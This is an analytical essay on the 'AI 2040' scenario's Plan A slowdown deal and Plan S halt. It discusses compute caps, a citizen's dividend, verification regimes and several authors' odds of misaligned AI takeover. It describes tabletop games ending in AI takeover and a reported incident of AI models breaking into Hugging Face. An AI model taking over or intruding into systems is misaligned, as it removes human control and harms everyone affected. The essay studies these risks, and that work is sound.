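Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate from 2029, it would take less than a year longer than in the story to reach 60 billion, so by this measure the build-out is only modestly faster than the current trend.

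Growth is much faster than average in the first years, though. The hundredfold increase from 2030 to 2033 that Davidson worried about requires growth of 4.6 times a year, nearly double the current rate. The next hundredfold increase, from 2033 to 2040, requires slightly less than one doubling a year.

Electricity supply could limit this. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 60 billion of them would need 42 terawatts, twelve times the world's average electricity output today. Future chips will be more efficient, but even with a tenfold improvement they would use more electricity than the world now generates. Robots might build the power stations, but the steepest growth in chips comes when machines still do only about a fifth of the world's work, so people would have to do much of the building.

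### How permit fees pay for the dividend

In Plan A, governments limit growth through cap and trade. They cap the total amount of compute and the number of robots, and owners need permits to operate them. Companies want more machines than the cap allows, so they bid up the price of a permit until it takes up much of the profit from an additional machine. The US government pays most of its permit revenue to American adults as the citizen's dividend.

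Krier calls the result "state-administered scarcity rents". In the discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the authors defends cap and trade as about the most libertarian way to impose such limits, since companies decide among themselves who uses the permits. The cap does create the revenue, as Krier says, but without it the owners of chips and robots would keep most of the gains, and the authors expect AI companies to gain the most.

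The United States has about 270 million adults, so a starting dividend of $45,000 each would cost $12 trillion a year. That is about 40% of the country's current output and well above current federal spending. A dividend of $1 million would cost $270 trillion, or nine times current output.

Whether the economy could pay that much depends on growth in the following years. If American output is $35 trillion before the boom, growth of 50% would take it to about $52 trillion in 2032, and doubling in each of the next three years would take it to $420 trillion in 2035. The dividend would use 23% of output in 2032 and 64% in 2035.

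If households spent the whole dividend on consumption, at most 36% of output could go into new machines. By the same textbook equation, for output to double in a year, equipment would then have to pay for itself in about four months. Many households would probably invest part of the dividend instead, but then they couldn't spend that part. The $1 million figure therefore requires growth near the cap every year and extraordinarily productive machines.

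A million dollars would also buy far more of some things than of others. AI 2040 predicts that automation would make goods and desk work very cheap, while land would become more expensive. Robots could put up an apartment block in central Boston for very little, but they couldn't add land there, and everyone bidding for it would have a million dollars a year too. People who already owned land would gain from both the dividend and rising land prices. Astral Codex Ten explains that the dividend is tied to compute because most other prices fall so fast.

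### What the rest of the world gets

Under the agreed split, the United States gets 35% of compute and robots, China gets 20% and everyone else gets 45%. Per person, the American share is about seven times as large as China's and 15 times as large as the share for people elsewhere.

One reason to fix growth by agreement, according to Alexander, is that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage over ten years and could easily crush its rival. Governments also confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which all parties monitor for dangerous technology.

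Most of the 45% goes to nuclear powers and to countries that have data centres or make chips. Hamamoto lists the plan's examples as the UK, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, India, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Most of these countries could obstruct the deal, by force or by withholding something it needs. A poor country with neither nuclear weapons nor chip factories has little to bargain with, even if its people lose their jobs to AI as quickly as people elsewhere.

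The American government sends money directly to about four billion adults abroad, excluding those in China, which has its own boom. At $1,200 each, this costs $4.8 trillion in 2032, more than twenty times what rich countries now give in official aid. In the poorest countries, $1,200 is more than an average year's income. Even so, an American adult receives 37 times as much in 2032 and 111 times as much in 2035, and the foreign share of the combined payments falls from 28% to 12%. AI 2040 calls the difference "a concession to political reality" and doesn't claim that it is fair. The fees belong to the American government, and American voters would have to agree to give any of them away.

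### Objections to 50% growth

James Pethokoukis, who writes about growth for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a pro-market think tank in Washington, made the best-known attack on these figures. *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026) suggests that readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if it rests on one plainly absurd premise. Hamamoto reports that he doubts any realistic scenario has 50% growth in a single year. Even 50% over five years, or about 8% a year, would be extraordinary for a rich country.

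The rule goes too far, since inspectors can count chips whether the economy grows by 5% or 50%. The million-dollar dividend does depend on the growth, however, and mainstream forecasts are far lower:

- **The Congressional Budget Office**, whose baseline Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) use, has AI adding 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth.
- **The research organisation RAND** compares a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Growth is 3.8 points a year higher on average in the second, which the report treats as an upper bound.
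- **Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI***, get 15% growth by 2030 in their most extreme case, with workers' share of income falling from 60% to 45%.

The last of these contradicts *AI 2040* less than it seems to, because it stops two years before the scenario's boom and covers only cognitive work. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* added investor caution and the difficulty of moving workers between jobs to its model, which still produced explosive growth near full automation. The model gave 12% growth when AI had automated 40% of tasks, while *AI 2040* has about 50% growth in a year when machines do 20% of labour by value. Share of tasks and share of labour value are different measures, since a task loses value as it gets cheaper, but the growth in *AI 2040* still seems to come very early.

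Krier thinks the authors move too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and fitted into organisations. AEI's *The end of work* describes similar delays in software, where a company has to put a new tool through security and legal review, find the budget, change its workflow and train thousands of people. Windfall Trust notes that the authors' model leaves out most obstacles of this kind. The model also assumes that inherently human work, such as care or live performance, adds almost nothing to output. If people would pay a lot for such work, their spending would shift towards it as goods became cheap, and the limited supply of human time would slow growth.

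Larsen replied that arguments about bottlenecks are usually disagreements about how capable AI will become. Once AI and robots can run the whole supply chain for chips and robots, he argued, fast growth follows in any reasonable model. RAND's result counts against that, because its model lets AI replace workers completely and still adds only a few percentage points to growth. Larsen also relied on the example of superintelligent AI running at 100 or 1,000 times human speed, which Plan A forbids until 2040. Kokotajlo's version fits the plan better. He thinks people find 50% growth fantastical because they picture today's AI with better software around it, when they should picture a huge new population of expert workers.

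The AI Futures Project is uncertain about the numbers. Hamamoto reports that it is confident only that AI will transform the economy and let governments build up the equivalent of massive sovereign wealth funds. That is consistent with growth of 15% as well as 50%, but the dividend would be far smaller at 15%. Slower growth would usually mean slower job losses too. It would be dangerous if AI took most desk jobs years before robots made goods cheap, because millions of people would then need support while the fees were still small.

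### Living without work

About 60% of American adults have a job today. A fall from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038 would eliminate about 95 million jobs in five years, compared with fewer than nine million in the recession of 2008 and 2009. Pethokoukis questioned whether people would accept such a decline, based on a version in which employment fell to 12%.

Some people would choose to stop working. A couple would receive $90,000 a year from the first dividend, before most of the jobs disappear, and few ordinary wages could compete with the later dividend of $1 million each. The employment rate doesn't distinguish people who quit from people whose employers replaced them. Kokotajlo expects people to feel very rich but to find the social changes "bewildering and scary". He predicts that old political factions will break up and new ideologies will form in response to new ideas, many of which AI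 will have discovered.

Some economists expect new jobs to appear because they have in the past. AEI cites research that found about 60% of American workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. But people filled those jobs because machines couldn't. In *AI 2040*, AI can match the best human experts in every field by 2035, so it could do most of the new jobs too. The work left for people would mostly be work that customers want a person to do, and nobody knows how much of that there would be.

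People without jobs would depend on the government to keep paying them. Kokotajlo worries that a government has less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* considers giving people capital that they could switch off, as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. It also points out that every developed country already supports many people whose labour it doesn't value highly, especially the elderly. This is only partly reassuring, because most workers expect to grow old themselves and the government needs their taxes, whereas under Plan A the fees come from a few companies.

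Anthropic has proposed accounts that would give children, young adults and workers at risk a stake in AI companies, according to Windfall Trust. A stake is harder for a new government to take away than a yearly payment, though its value would still depend on the data centres. The plan requires each side to destroy its new chips if the deal with China collapses. Most of the dividend would then disappear, at a time when hardly anyone had a wage to fall back on. Voters would have a strong reason to oppose destroying the chips, even if China had broken the agreement.

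## Plan S: governments halt frontier AI development

Under Plan S, governments stop companies from building more capable AI. People therefore never come to depend on income from data centres that governments would have to destroy if a deal were broken. In Hamamoto's summary of the chapter, the new president says that "what we need is for nobody to build god" and seeks a worldwide moratorium, to which China agrees.

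Governments track most of the world's AI chips, as they do in Plan A, and check that nobody is using them for large training runs. They also ban research into better algorithms. Existing data centres stay open and the public keeps its current models. People can use those models about twice as much as before, because companies no longer need chips for training. This increase fits the estimates of research spending that Kokotajlo cited to the Senate. By the end of 2030, the Consortium covers 99% of the world's AI compute and all of its advanced chipmaking capacity.

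Covert projects appear all over the world but advance slowly. Computer scientists come to see AI research much as biologists see human cloning, and talented people go into other fields. Progress is at least ten times slower than before the moratorium, so the year of progress between the 2029 fork and the automated coder would take at least ten years.

The comparison with cloning is optimistic. A cloned human would give no army or company much of an advantage, so biologists have had little reason to break the taboo, but an AI researcher who broke the ban could offer a government a large advantage. Inspectors can't check what people are working out on a whiteboard, so the ban on algorithm research depends heavily on a taboo against it.

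### What would end the halt

The closest real proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while leaving people free to use current AI. In an earlier MIRI report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), countries would first develop the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, which the report calls an off switch, and might later use it to impose a halt. A government that isn't convinced it needs a halt could still agree to build the switch.

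Versions of the halt differ mainly in what would end it. In the blog post *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) defines Plan S as an indefinite halt intended to last at least a few years. He lists possible conditions for resuming development: progress in alignment, working lie detectors, more intelligent humans, or "uploads" (human minds running on computers).

In a passage that hardlyworking1 quotes, *AI 2040* says the best versions of Plan S are openly temporary from the start. Governments stop frontier AI from becoming more capable, spend several years planning a safe way forward, and then let development resume. This approach is close to Plan A, which also opens with a pause in training. A president could therefore sign much the same first-year deal under either plan and decide later how long the pause should last.

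### Stopping or continuing slowly

A halt is easier to run than Plan A because its regulators enforce a rule against new training, while Plan A's regulators must keep judging which new systems are safe. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper, its model becomes subtly smarter, and academics complain to the American regulator. The regulator's 200 staff are also dealing with biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulator makes progress with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later there are hints that it makes AI more inclined to scheme. The reader doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half.

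Plan S only postpones this problem, since anyone who wants to resume frontier development will still need regulators who can make those judgements. But it gives governments years to train them, and in the meantime no official's mistake lets someone build a more dangerous system.

AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A. It recommends Plan A because its authors expect any deal to break down eventually. Under a halt, alignment researchers can study only the models that existed when it began and can't hand their work to better ones. If the deal collapses, the race restarts with less safety research done than under Plan A.

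According to *AI 2040*, the choice depends on how stable the deal is, how much stronger AI helps with safety, and how dangerous that AI is. A simple calculation shows how these interact. Suppose the safety work takes ten years with help from stronger AI and 30 years without it. Let h be the chance that the deal collapses in any given year, and d the chance that the stronger AI causes a catastrophe while the deal is still in force. If a plan succeeds only when the deal outlasts the safety work, Plan A is better when

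(1 − d) × (1 − h)¹⁰ > (1 − h)³⁰, or d < 1 − (1 − h)²⁰

| Chance of collapse each year | Deal lasts 10 years | Deal lasts 30 years | Plan A is better if the danger from stronger AI is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 52% | 14% | 73% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 46% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 18% |

The top row matches the group's ten-year estimate for Plan A's deal. At that rate, even someone who thinks Plan A's AI is very dangerous should prefer Plan A to a 30-year halt. If the deal is durable, a fairly modest danger is enough to make the halt better. If stronger AI saves no time, the halt is better however fragile the deal is. The 30 years are only an illustration, but supporters of the two plans disagree mostly about that number and d.

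The calculation also assumes that both deals would be equally durable, but nobody knows whether they would be. Lifland guesses that a halt would be more fragile, because under the other deal better AI could help governments develop technology that stabilises the agreement. A supporter of Plan S could answer that a flat ban on training is a clearer line than a moving limit, so governments would find it harder to cross gradually.

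It also treats every collapse as equally bad, which biases the comparison against Plan S. By Forethought's figures, if the Plan A deal failed in 2033, its extra chips would shorten an intelligence explosion to about two weeks. If governments had also frozen the stock of chips under Plan S, a race after its collapse would still take something like a year. People would have done less safety research, but they would have more time to notice trouble and negotiate again.

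### How long a halt might last

The authors worry more about collapse than about successful cheating. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's survey of reactions, one of them estimated that successful cheating was about a fifth as likely as collapse by 2040 under Plan A.

Alexander compares such a deal to arms control. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Its successor, New START, allowed each side 1,550 strategic warheads, according to the Quincy Institute. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). Together the two treaties were in force for about 30 years. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the nuclear agreement with Iran "barely made it two years".

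A halt that lasted as long as the START treaties would give researchers the full 30 years in the example above. An agreement that lasted only as long as the Iran agreement would fail under either plan, and Plan A would also achieve little in two years.

The Iran agreement ended because a new American president didn't want it. When the United States withdrew in 2018, international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Friedman points out that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a deal, but can't give it a reason to stay in as technology, leaders and relative power change. Plan S would face the same risk, because it would have to last through several American elections.

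Public opinion might help bring about a halt. In a poll published alongside an open letter calling for a moratorium, 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development (Fortune, 2025). Max Tegmark, whose organisation circulated the letter, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race. That goes too far, because people can reject the status quo without wanting a halt. The poll also didn't test whether support would hold if the stock market crashed.

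Nuclear treaties differ from an AI halt in ways that cut in both directions:

- **What a cheat could gain.** Under START, both countries kept enough weapons to destroy each other, so a few hidden warheads would have changed little. A hidden lead in AI might be decisive.
- **What a cheat would risk.** A country can build an extra warhead without much fear that it will turn on its owner. A government that believes superintelligence would kill its own people has a reason to comply even if its rival doesn't.
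- **How quickly a race could restart.** New warheads and missiles take years to build. Plan S leaves its data centres running, and their owners could switch them back to training within weeks.
- **How many countries must agree.** Most nuclear arms control has been between two countries. Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Arms Control* (2025) describes a multilateral version as "a completely novel case". The Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept most countries from building nuclear weapons since 1970, but it let five powers keep theirs.

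The speed of Plan S is another difficulty. The president takes office in 2029 and has nearly all the world's compute under control by the end of 2030. Governments have moved that fast in wartime, but *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that START followed nine years of intermittent negotiation.

The aftermath of New START's extension may be the most useful precedent. The United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years in 2021, just before it expired. In his essay *Beyond New START*, Ed Ifft warned that they might "fritter away" what looked like plenty of time to negotiate a replacement. By December 2025, his colleagues at the Hoover Institution thought the two governments had done so. A halt to AI development would also give governments time, and they could waste it just as easily once the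 emergency seemed to be over.

### The case that Plan A does too little

In Mowshowitz's survey, Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, praises Plan A as the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen but doubts it would work as written. He expects people who work with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people who have come that far are unlikely to listen. But he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks "has a shot".

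This is a strong argument because it casts doubt on the main benefit of continuing. Plan A saves time only if AI can do the hard parts of alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. AI might be good at running experiments and writing code, but alignment research might mainly be short of deep new ideas, which are hard for people to check. In that case, Plan A would bring the world much closer to superintelligence without progress on the central problem. The results of the 2030s would settle much of this, but Soares worries that researchers would misread them.

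Supporters of a long halt still have to say what people would do with the time. One reader of the launch post proposed making people more intelligent. He suspected that humanity is as far from understanding alignment as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted to leave the problem to wiser descendants. A co-author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations (from average to about the top 0.1%) was very unlikely even in 60 years. He added that a few brilliant people might just build superintelligence faster, since many of those racing to build it now are already very clever. He had as much hope for better public debate and lie detectors as for raising intelligence.

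The author is right that intelligence alone doesn't make people cautious. But his alternatives don't obviously need AI as capable as the best human experts either, so people could also pursue them during a halt.

### Dismantling the chip supply chain

Governments could also make a halt last by destroying the equipment needed to resume development. The reader who distrusted Plan A's regulators suggested that China, the United States and its allies destroy many of their AI chips, the factories that make them, the most advanced chip-printing machines and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that the knowledge was lost. He estimated that if the deal then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier AI again, and they could use that time to revive the deal.

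One author thought Plan S was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. Larsen lists a milder version among the plans that might compete with Plan A, in which treaties limit how many AI chips countries own or produce. A contributor to the scenario prefers to restrict the supply of chips while algorithms slowly improve, which he thinks could often gain 15 to 30 years.

The author's main objection was that hidden chips would matter more under Plan S than under Plan A. A secret stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about one part in 600,000 of the world's AI compute in 2034 under Plan A. It would be one part in 2,800 of the world's stock in 2029, and one in 28 if governments had destroyed 99% of that stock. He imagined that in 2040 talks about restarting AI were still going on, while a covert project had made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and was a few years from automating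 AI research.

The reader replied that governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories probably wouldn't want a covert project. He put the chance that spies would discover one at over 70%, and expected other countries to bomb it. He believed that chips mostly wear out after about five years of use and that the project couldn't buy replacements. He added that even if the project built a very capable AI, that AI would have no robot factories or drone armies to take over, unlike in Plan A. Another participant objected that fear doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, because two frightened governments would set a lower limit but each would still gain by slightly exceeding it.

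Larsen's figures suggest that a covert project's chips would wear out before it could complete an intelligence explosion. He estimates that cutting compute tenfold makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. In *AI 2040*, a leading company has about 15 million H100-equivalents before the deal, or 150 times the project's hidden stock. If his estimate holds that far, a takeoff that would have taken the company one year would take the project about 50, or between 15 and 90 across the interval. A much better algorithm could speed up the project, so governments would still need to restrict research after dismantling the factories.

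A halt would also be expensive. The reader first guessed that investors would lose at most twice as much as under Plan A, then accepted that Plan A's initial crash might be only 30% to 50% as large as Plan S's. He expected little effect outside the AI industry. That seems too optimistic, because Chinese factories have made AI chips with older lithography machines, which also make chips for phones, cars and medical equipment. A thorough ban would have to cover those machines too.

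### What delay would cost

A halt delays any benefits of more capable AI. Alexander thinks blocking technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. In his view, even a little of it causes preventable poverty and death, and a lot can leave a civilisation stuck in pessimism. Plan A appeals to him partly because it promises cures for cancer by 2035. Under Plan S, doctors and companies would get more use out of existing models but wouldn't get better ones.

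A halt also prolongs exposure to dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander argues that during a delay, the risk from AI falls and the accumulated risk from everything else rises, until further waiting does more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades away, not centuries. He includes falling birth rates among the dangers, though a commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that they don't threaten humanity's existence on any reasonable timescale.

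The reader who wanted to dismantle the factories was willing to wait a century. He hoped that by 2126 the great powers might get on as well as France and Germany do now. Another participant answered that a century's delay would lose far more than twice as much as a decade's. At a real interest rate of 2%, a ten-year delay reduces a benefit's present value by 18%, and a 100-year delay reduces it by 86%. The loss from the longer delay would be only twice as large at a rate of about 7%, which is far above what governments usually pay to borrow after inflation.

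But a much smaller benefit can justify the early years of a halt. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. Even if advanced AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than it would let die if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points. The first few years of a halt could plausibly lower the risk by that much, since governments would use them to set up inspections and secure data centres. The thirtieth year would be much harder to justify unless researchers were still learning from 30-year-old models.

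## How likely the authors think each path and its outcomes are

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the risk, which the AI Futures Project has estimated for most of its paths. Three of its estimates are easy to confuse: the chance that the United States takes a path and, if it does, the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover and the chance of a great future.

In July, Hamamoto mistakenly reported 42% as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success, an error he has since corrected. The 42% is Eli Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States attempts Plan A. The authors give only a 3% to 15% chance that the United States will attempt it.

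### Lifland's table

Lifland published his estimates in the supplement that compares the plans. He assumes the United States attempts each plan from early 2029, and he gives his median across the ways it might carry the plan out. The last column shows the range of odds given by five authors: Lifland, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Dean and Greenblatt.

| Path | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Great future if there is no takeover | Odds that the US takes this path |
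|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 58% | 3–15% |
| Plan B | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 50% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+ | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 56% | 8–25% |
| Plan C | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 50% | 10–20% |
| Plan D | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% | 25–50% |

The fifth column divides the chance of a great future by the chance of avoiding takeover. This assumes that a great future requires avoiding takeover. Lifland didn't provide this column himself.

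Multiplying the five authors' odds for each path by Lifland's odds for each outcome on that path gives a 1% to 6% chance that the United States attempts Plan A and gets a great future. The chance that it races and AI takes over is 19% to 38%.

The future can go badly even if people keep control of AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about a tabletop exercise, a game in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In that game, the players had solved alignment, but the American president still became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Lifland gives Plan B a slightly better chance than Plan C+ of avoiding takeover, but the same chance of a great future. That fits the authors' warning that sabotage could lead to war and leave the president in command of the only American project.

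Plan S has no row. The authors count the chance that a president chooses it under "Other", and Lifland gives no odds for its outcomes. The most likely reason is that his table compares plans by the length of takeoff, and takeoff under Plan S wouldn't begin until the halt ended or broke down. The outcome would then depend on what governments did, which could be anything from Plan A to a new race.

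Larsen gives Plan D 50%, and the lowest odds anyone gives each of plans A, B, C+ and C add up to 29%. That leaves him at most 21% for "Other", which includes a halt.

The omission matters because the supplement lists Plan S first among the plans that might compete with Plan A. Lifland's numbers support choosing Plan A over plans B, C and D, but they don't help in choosing between a slowdown and a halt.

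### How time and resources enter the estimates

Lifland estimated how long takeoff would last under each plan and how much safety work people could do, then used both estimates to judge the odds. Plan A and Plan D differ greatly.

| | Plan A | Plan D | Plan A as a multiple of Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | About 6 years | About 1 year | 6 |
| Safety researcher-years | 1 million | 200 | 5,000 |
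| Safety compute, in H100-equivalent-years | 100 billion | 500,000 | 200,000 |

If all this work took place during takeoff, Plan D would have about 200 safety researchers at a time and Plan A about 170,000. Plan D's 500,000 H100-equivalents would be about 3% of the compute one leading company has before the deal in *AI 2040*, which meets the plan's 1% minimum for safety.

Most of the difference in compute comes from data centres that companies would have to build after the deal begins. All the AI chips in the world in 2029, running only safety research for six years, would provide less than 2 billion H100-equivalent-years, about a sixtieth of the Plan A figure. Governments are supposed to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails.

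More time and chips don't improve safety at a fixed rate. Plan C's takeoff lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D's, yet Lifland gives it a 15 percentage point better chance of avoiding takeover. Plan A's takeoff lasts four and a half years longer than Plan C+'s, and its chance is 27 points better. Much of Plan C's advantage presumably comes from companies spending more of their compute on safety. Some may also come from the fact that a company willing to slow down and give up part of its lead probably takes the danger more seriously in other ways.

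The group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises. Most began a few months before AI research was automated, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they usually ended with superintelligent AIs that could easily take over if they were misaligned. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of the ten, governments restricted compute without monitoring how companies used it, and researchers made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over.

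These games are weak evidence about the odds. The person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned, so a game can show how governments might behave but not how hard alignment is. Ten games are also too few to distinguish a 72% chance of avoiding takeover from a 50% chance.

### What a shift from Plan D to Plan A would be worth

Suppose that a campaign raised the chance of Plan A by ten percentage points and lowered the chance of Plan D by the same amount. Lifland's medians give these changes:

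- **Takeover risk** is 75% under Plan D and 28% under Plan A. The overall risk would fall by 0.10 × 47, or 4.7 points.
- **The chance of a great future** is 10% under Plan D and 42% under Plan A. The overall chance would rise by 0.10 × 32, or 3.2 points.

This calculation treats Lifland's medians as averages and assumes that all ten points come from Plan D. If they came from Plan C+ instead, takeover risk would fall by only 2.7 points. The calculation also assumes that a government would carry out Plan A equally well whether the campaign persuaded it or it chose the plan unprompted. A reluctant government might do worse, for example by appointing weak regulators or dropping the rules on openness.

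By the same method, moving ten percentage points from Plan D to Plan C+ would lower takeover risk by two points. A campaign for Plan A would therefore have to shift at least 43% as much probability as a campaign for domestic regulation to prevent as much risk. That would be difficult, since any deal with China would be harder to get than American rules. The comparison leaves out the possibility that domestic rules would lead to a deal, which Kokotajlo now thinks is the better route.

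Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion before he worked on *AI 2040*. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he recommended focusing mainly on his own plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. A plan with better odds isn't necessarily the best one to work on.

### Where the authors disagree

The authors give similar estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A, from 70% to 81%. Their estimates for Plan D, which use looser assumptions than those behind Lifland's table, range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt). They also disagree about how likely the race is and how dangerous a short slowdown would be.

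| Author | Odds that the US takes Plan D | Risk of misaligned takeover under Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen | 50% | About 70% |
| Kokotajlo | 30% | About 70% |
| Dean | 30% | About 50% |
| Greenblatt | 28% | About 20% |
| Lifland | 25% | About 50% |
| Halstead | No estimate | About 33% |

All five who gave odds for the paths rated Plan D the most likely. The disagreement over Plan C seems to be mostly about how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks, unlike Kokotajlo, that a few months of careful work might be enough for alignment would find Plan C much safer.

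These differences make Plan A much more valuable to Kokotajlo than to Greenblatt. On Kokotajlo's estimates, shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower takeover risk by at least six points, compared with at most 2.6 on Greenblatt's. Both want Plan A, but Greenblatt has less reason to favour it over a plan that is easier to achieve.

Greenblatt's figure for Plan C is also about as low as the lowest takeover risk any author gives for Plan A. That doesn't mean he thinks the two plans are equally safe, because the Plan C figures assume a particular story, in which companies pause and then spend 20% of their compute on safety, while the Plan A figures cover many ways of carrying out the plan. Lifland's answers also depend on how the question is worded. He gives about 50% for the Plan C story, but his table implies 60%.

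In 2025, Greenblatt put takeover risk at 7% under his own Plan A, while none of the authors now puts it below 19% for the Plan A in *AI 2040*. At least part of the gap comes from how the two plans are defined, since Greenblatt's allowed ten years for safety work and Lifland expects a takeoff of about six years. Greenblatt's 75% estimate of takeover risk was for Plan E, which had almost no safety work. He now estimates 45% for a race that spends at least 1% on safety.

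80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo gave a lower figure, a roughly 15% chance of "total catastrophe" even under Plan A. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. An AI could take over without killing everyone, so his figure may be consistent with a takeover risk of 19% or more.

### Kokotajlo's revision

Kokotajlo changed his odds within a month of the launch. In a Lawfare interview on 3 August, the host said Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures. Lifland's supplement still had the older estimate for Plan D when Hamamoto reread it in October.

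The host linked the change to the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo pointed to the open letter from AI company employees and the favourable responses from OpenAI and Anthropic. He took these as a sign that the companies no longer simply intended to race. He had also told 80,000 Hours that governance was going better than he had expected and alignment somewhat worse.

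The estimated probability of Plan D fell by ten percentage points and that of Plan A rose by only three, so the other seven points went to other paths. If those paths were plans B, C and C+, Lifland's figures imply that overall takeover risk fell by about three points. Kokotajlo had come to think a full-speed race less likely, but he still thought a verified deal improbable.

The 80,000 Hours summary gives a different range for Plan A, putting the authors' odds of Plan A "or something like it" at 5% to 20%. These numbers are probably higher because the broader wording could include a deal with inspections but without total research transparency.

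### How much weight the numbers can bear

Hamamoto quotes Lifland as "confident in the conclusion that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B-D", and the supplement calls the estimates rough best guesses whose exact values don't affect the recommendation. The useful test is therefore whether the ranking would hold if the estimates were wrong.

Plan A would probably have a better chance of avoiding takeover than Plan D. Even Greenblatt, who is the least worried about the race, puts its chance at least 15 percentage points higher. But the authors work together and share many assumptions, so the spread of their opinions understates the uncertainty. If superintelligence is decades away, as some critics believe, the estimates don't apply.

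Plan A's advantage over Plan B is less secure, because the group gives the deal a 48% chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years. Suppose that every such failure returned the world to Plan D's 25% chance of avoiding takeover. Even if the deal were perfectly safe for as long as it held, the overall chance would be

0.52 × 100% + 0.48 × 25% = 64%

which is below Lifland's 72%. He could reasonably count only failures during the six-year takeoff. At the same yearly rate, about a third of deals would fail in that time, and 72% becomes possible, but only if the deal is about 94% safe while it holds. That would be very safe for a plan whose likeliest failure, in Kokotajlo's view, is that regulators mistakenly approve dangerous AI.

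The figures fit together more easily if many failures are partial, or if a failed Plan A leaves the world much safer than Plan D. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a collapse would leave people no worse off than if they had never made the deal, and perhaps somewhat better off because they would understand AI better. That improvement may not be enough to reconcile the figures. If the full 48% of deals collapsed, the chance of avoiding takeover after a collapse would have to be at least 42%, even if the deals that held carried no takeover risk.

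Tom Davidson's warning in Forethought points the other way, since a race after a collapse would have far more chips. Kokotajlo's reply to Lawfare relied on destroying the new compute. He also guessed that ten times the compute would make AI research about three times as fast, not the five times that Davidson used. On Kokotajlo's guess, a hundred times the compute would shorten a year-long intelligence explosion to about five weeks, compared with two weeks on Davidson's figure.

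Suppose the deal gives an 80% chance of avoiding takeover while it holds, and fails 48% of the time. If the odds after a failure are the same as Plan D's, the overall chance of avoiding takeover is 54%, just above Plan B's 50%. If the extra chips cut the chance after a failure to 10%, the total is 46%, below Plan B and about level with Plan C+. Plan A would still be much better than the race on either assumption, but the claim that it is *substantially* better than every plan without a deal depends on the deal lasting or on a good chance of avoiding takeover after it fails.

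Bayesian Investor's blog review, *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), doubts that a faster explosion is necessarily more dangerous. It argues that knowledge of alignment would improve while the deal lasted, and that people and AIs would have some control over the speed. This is a reasonable defence of Lifland's estimate if researchers make steady progress on alignment from the start. The defence is weaker if most of the progress comes late, as in the scenario, where alignment doesn't become a science until 2038.

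### Many steps and a detailed story

Plan A also needs several unlikely things to happen. When asked which part was least likely, Kokotajlo named three candidates: a major deal with China, making the companies go much slower than they could, and total research transparency. He thought transparency was probably the least likely.

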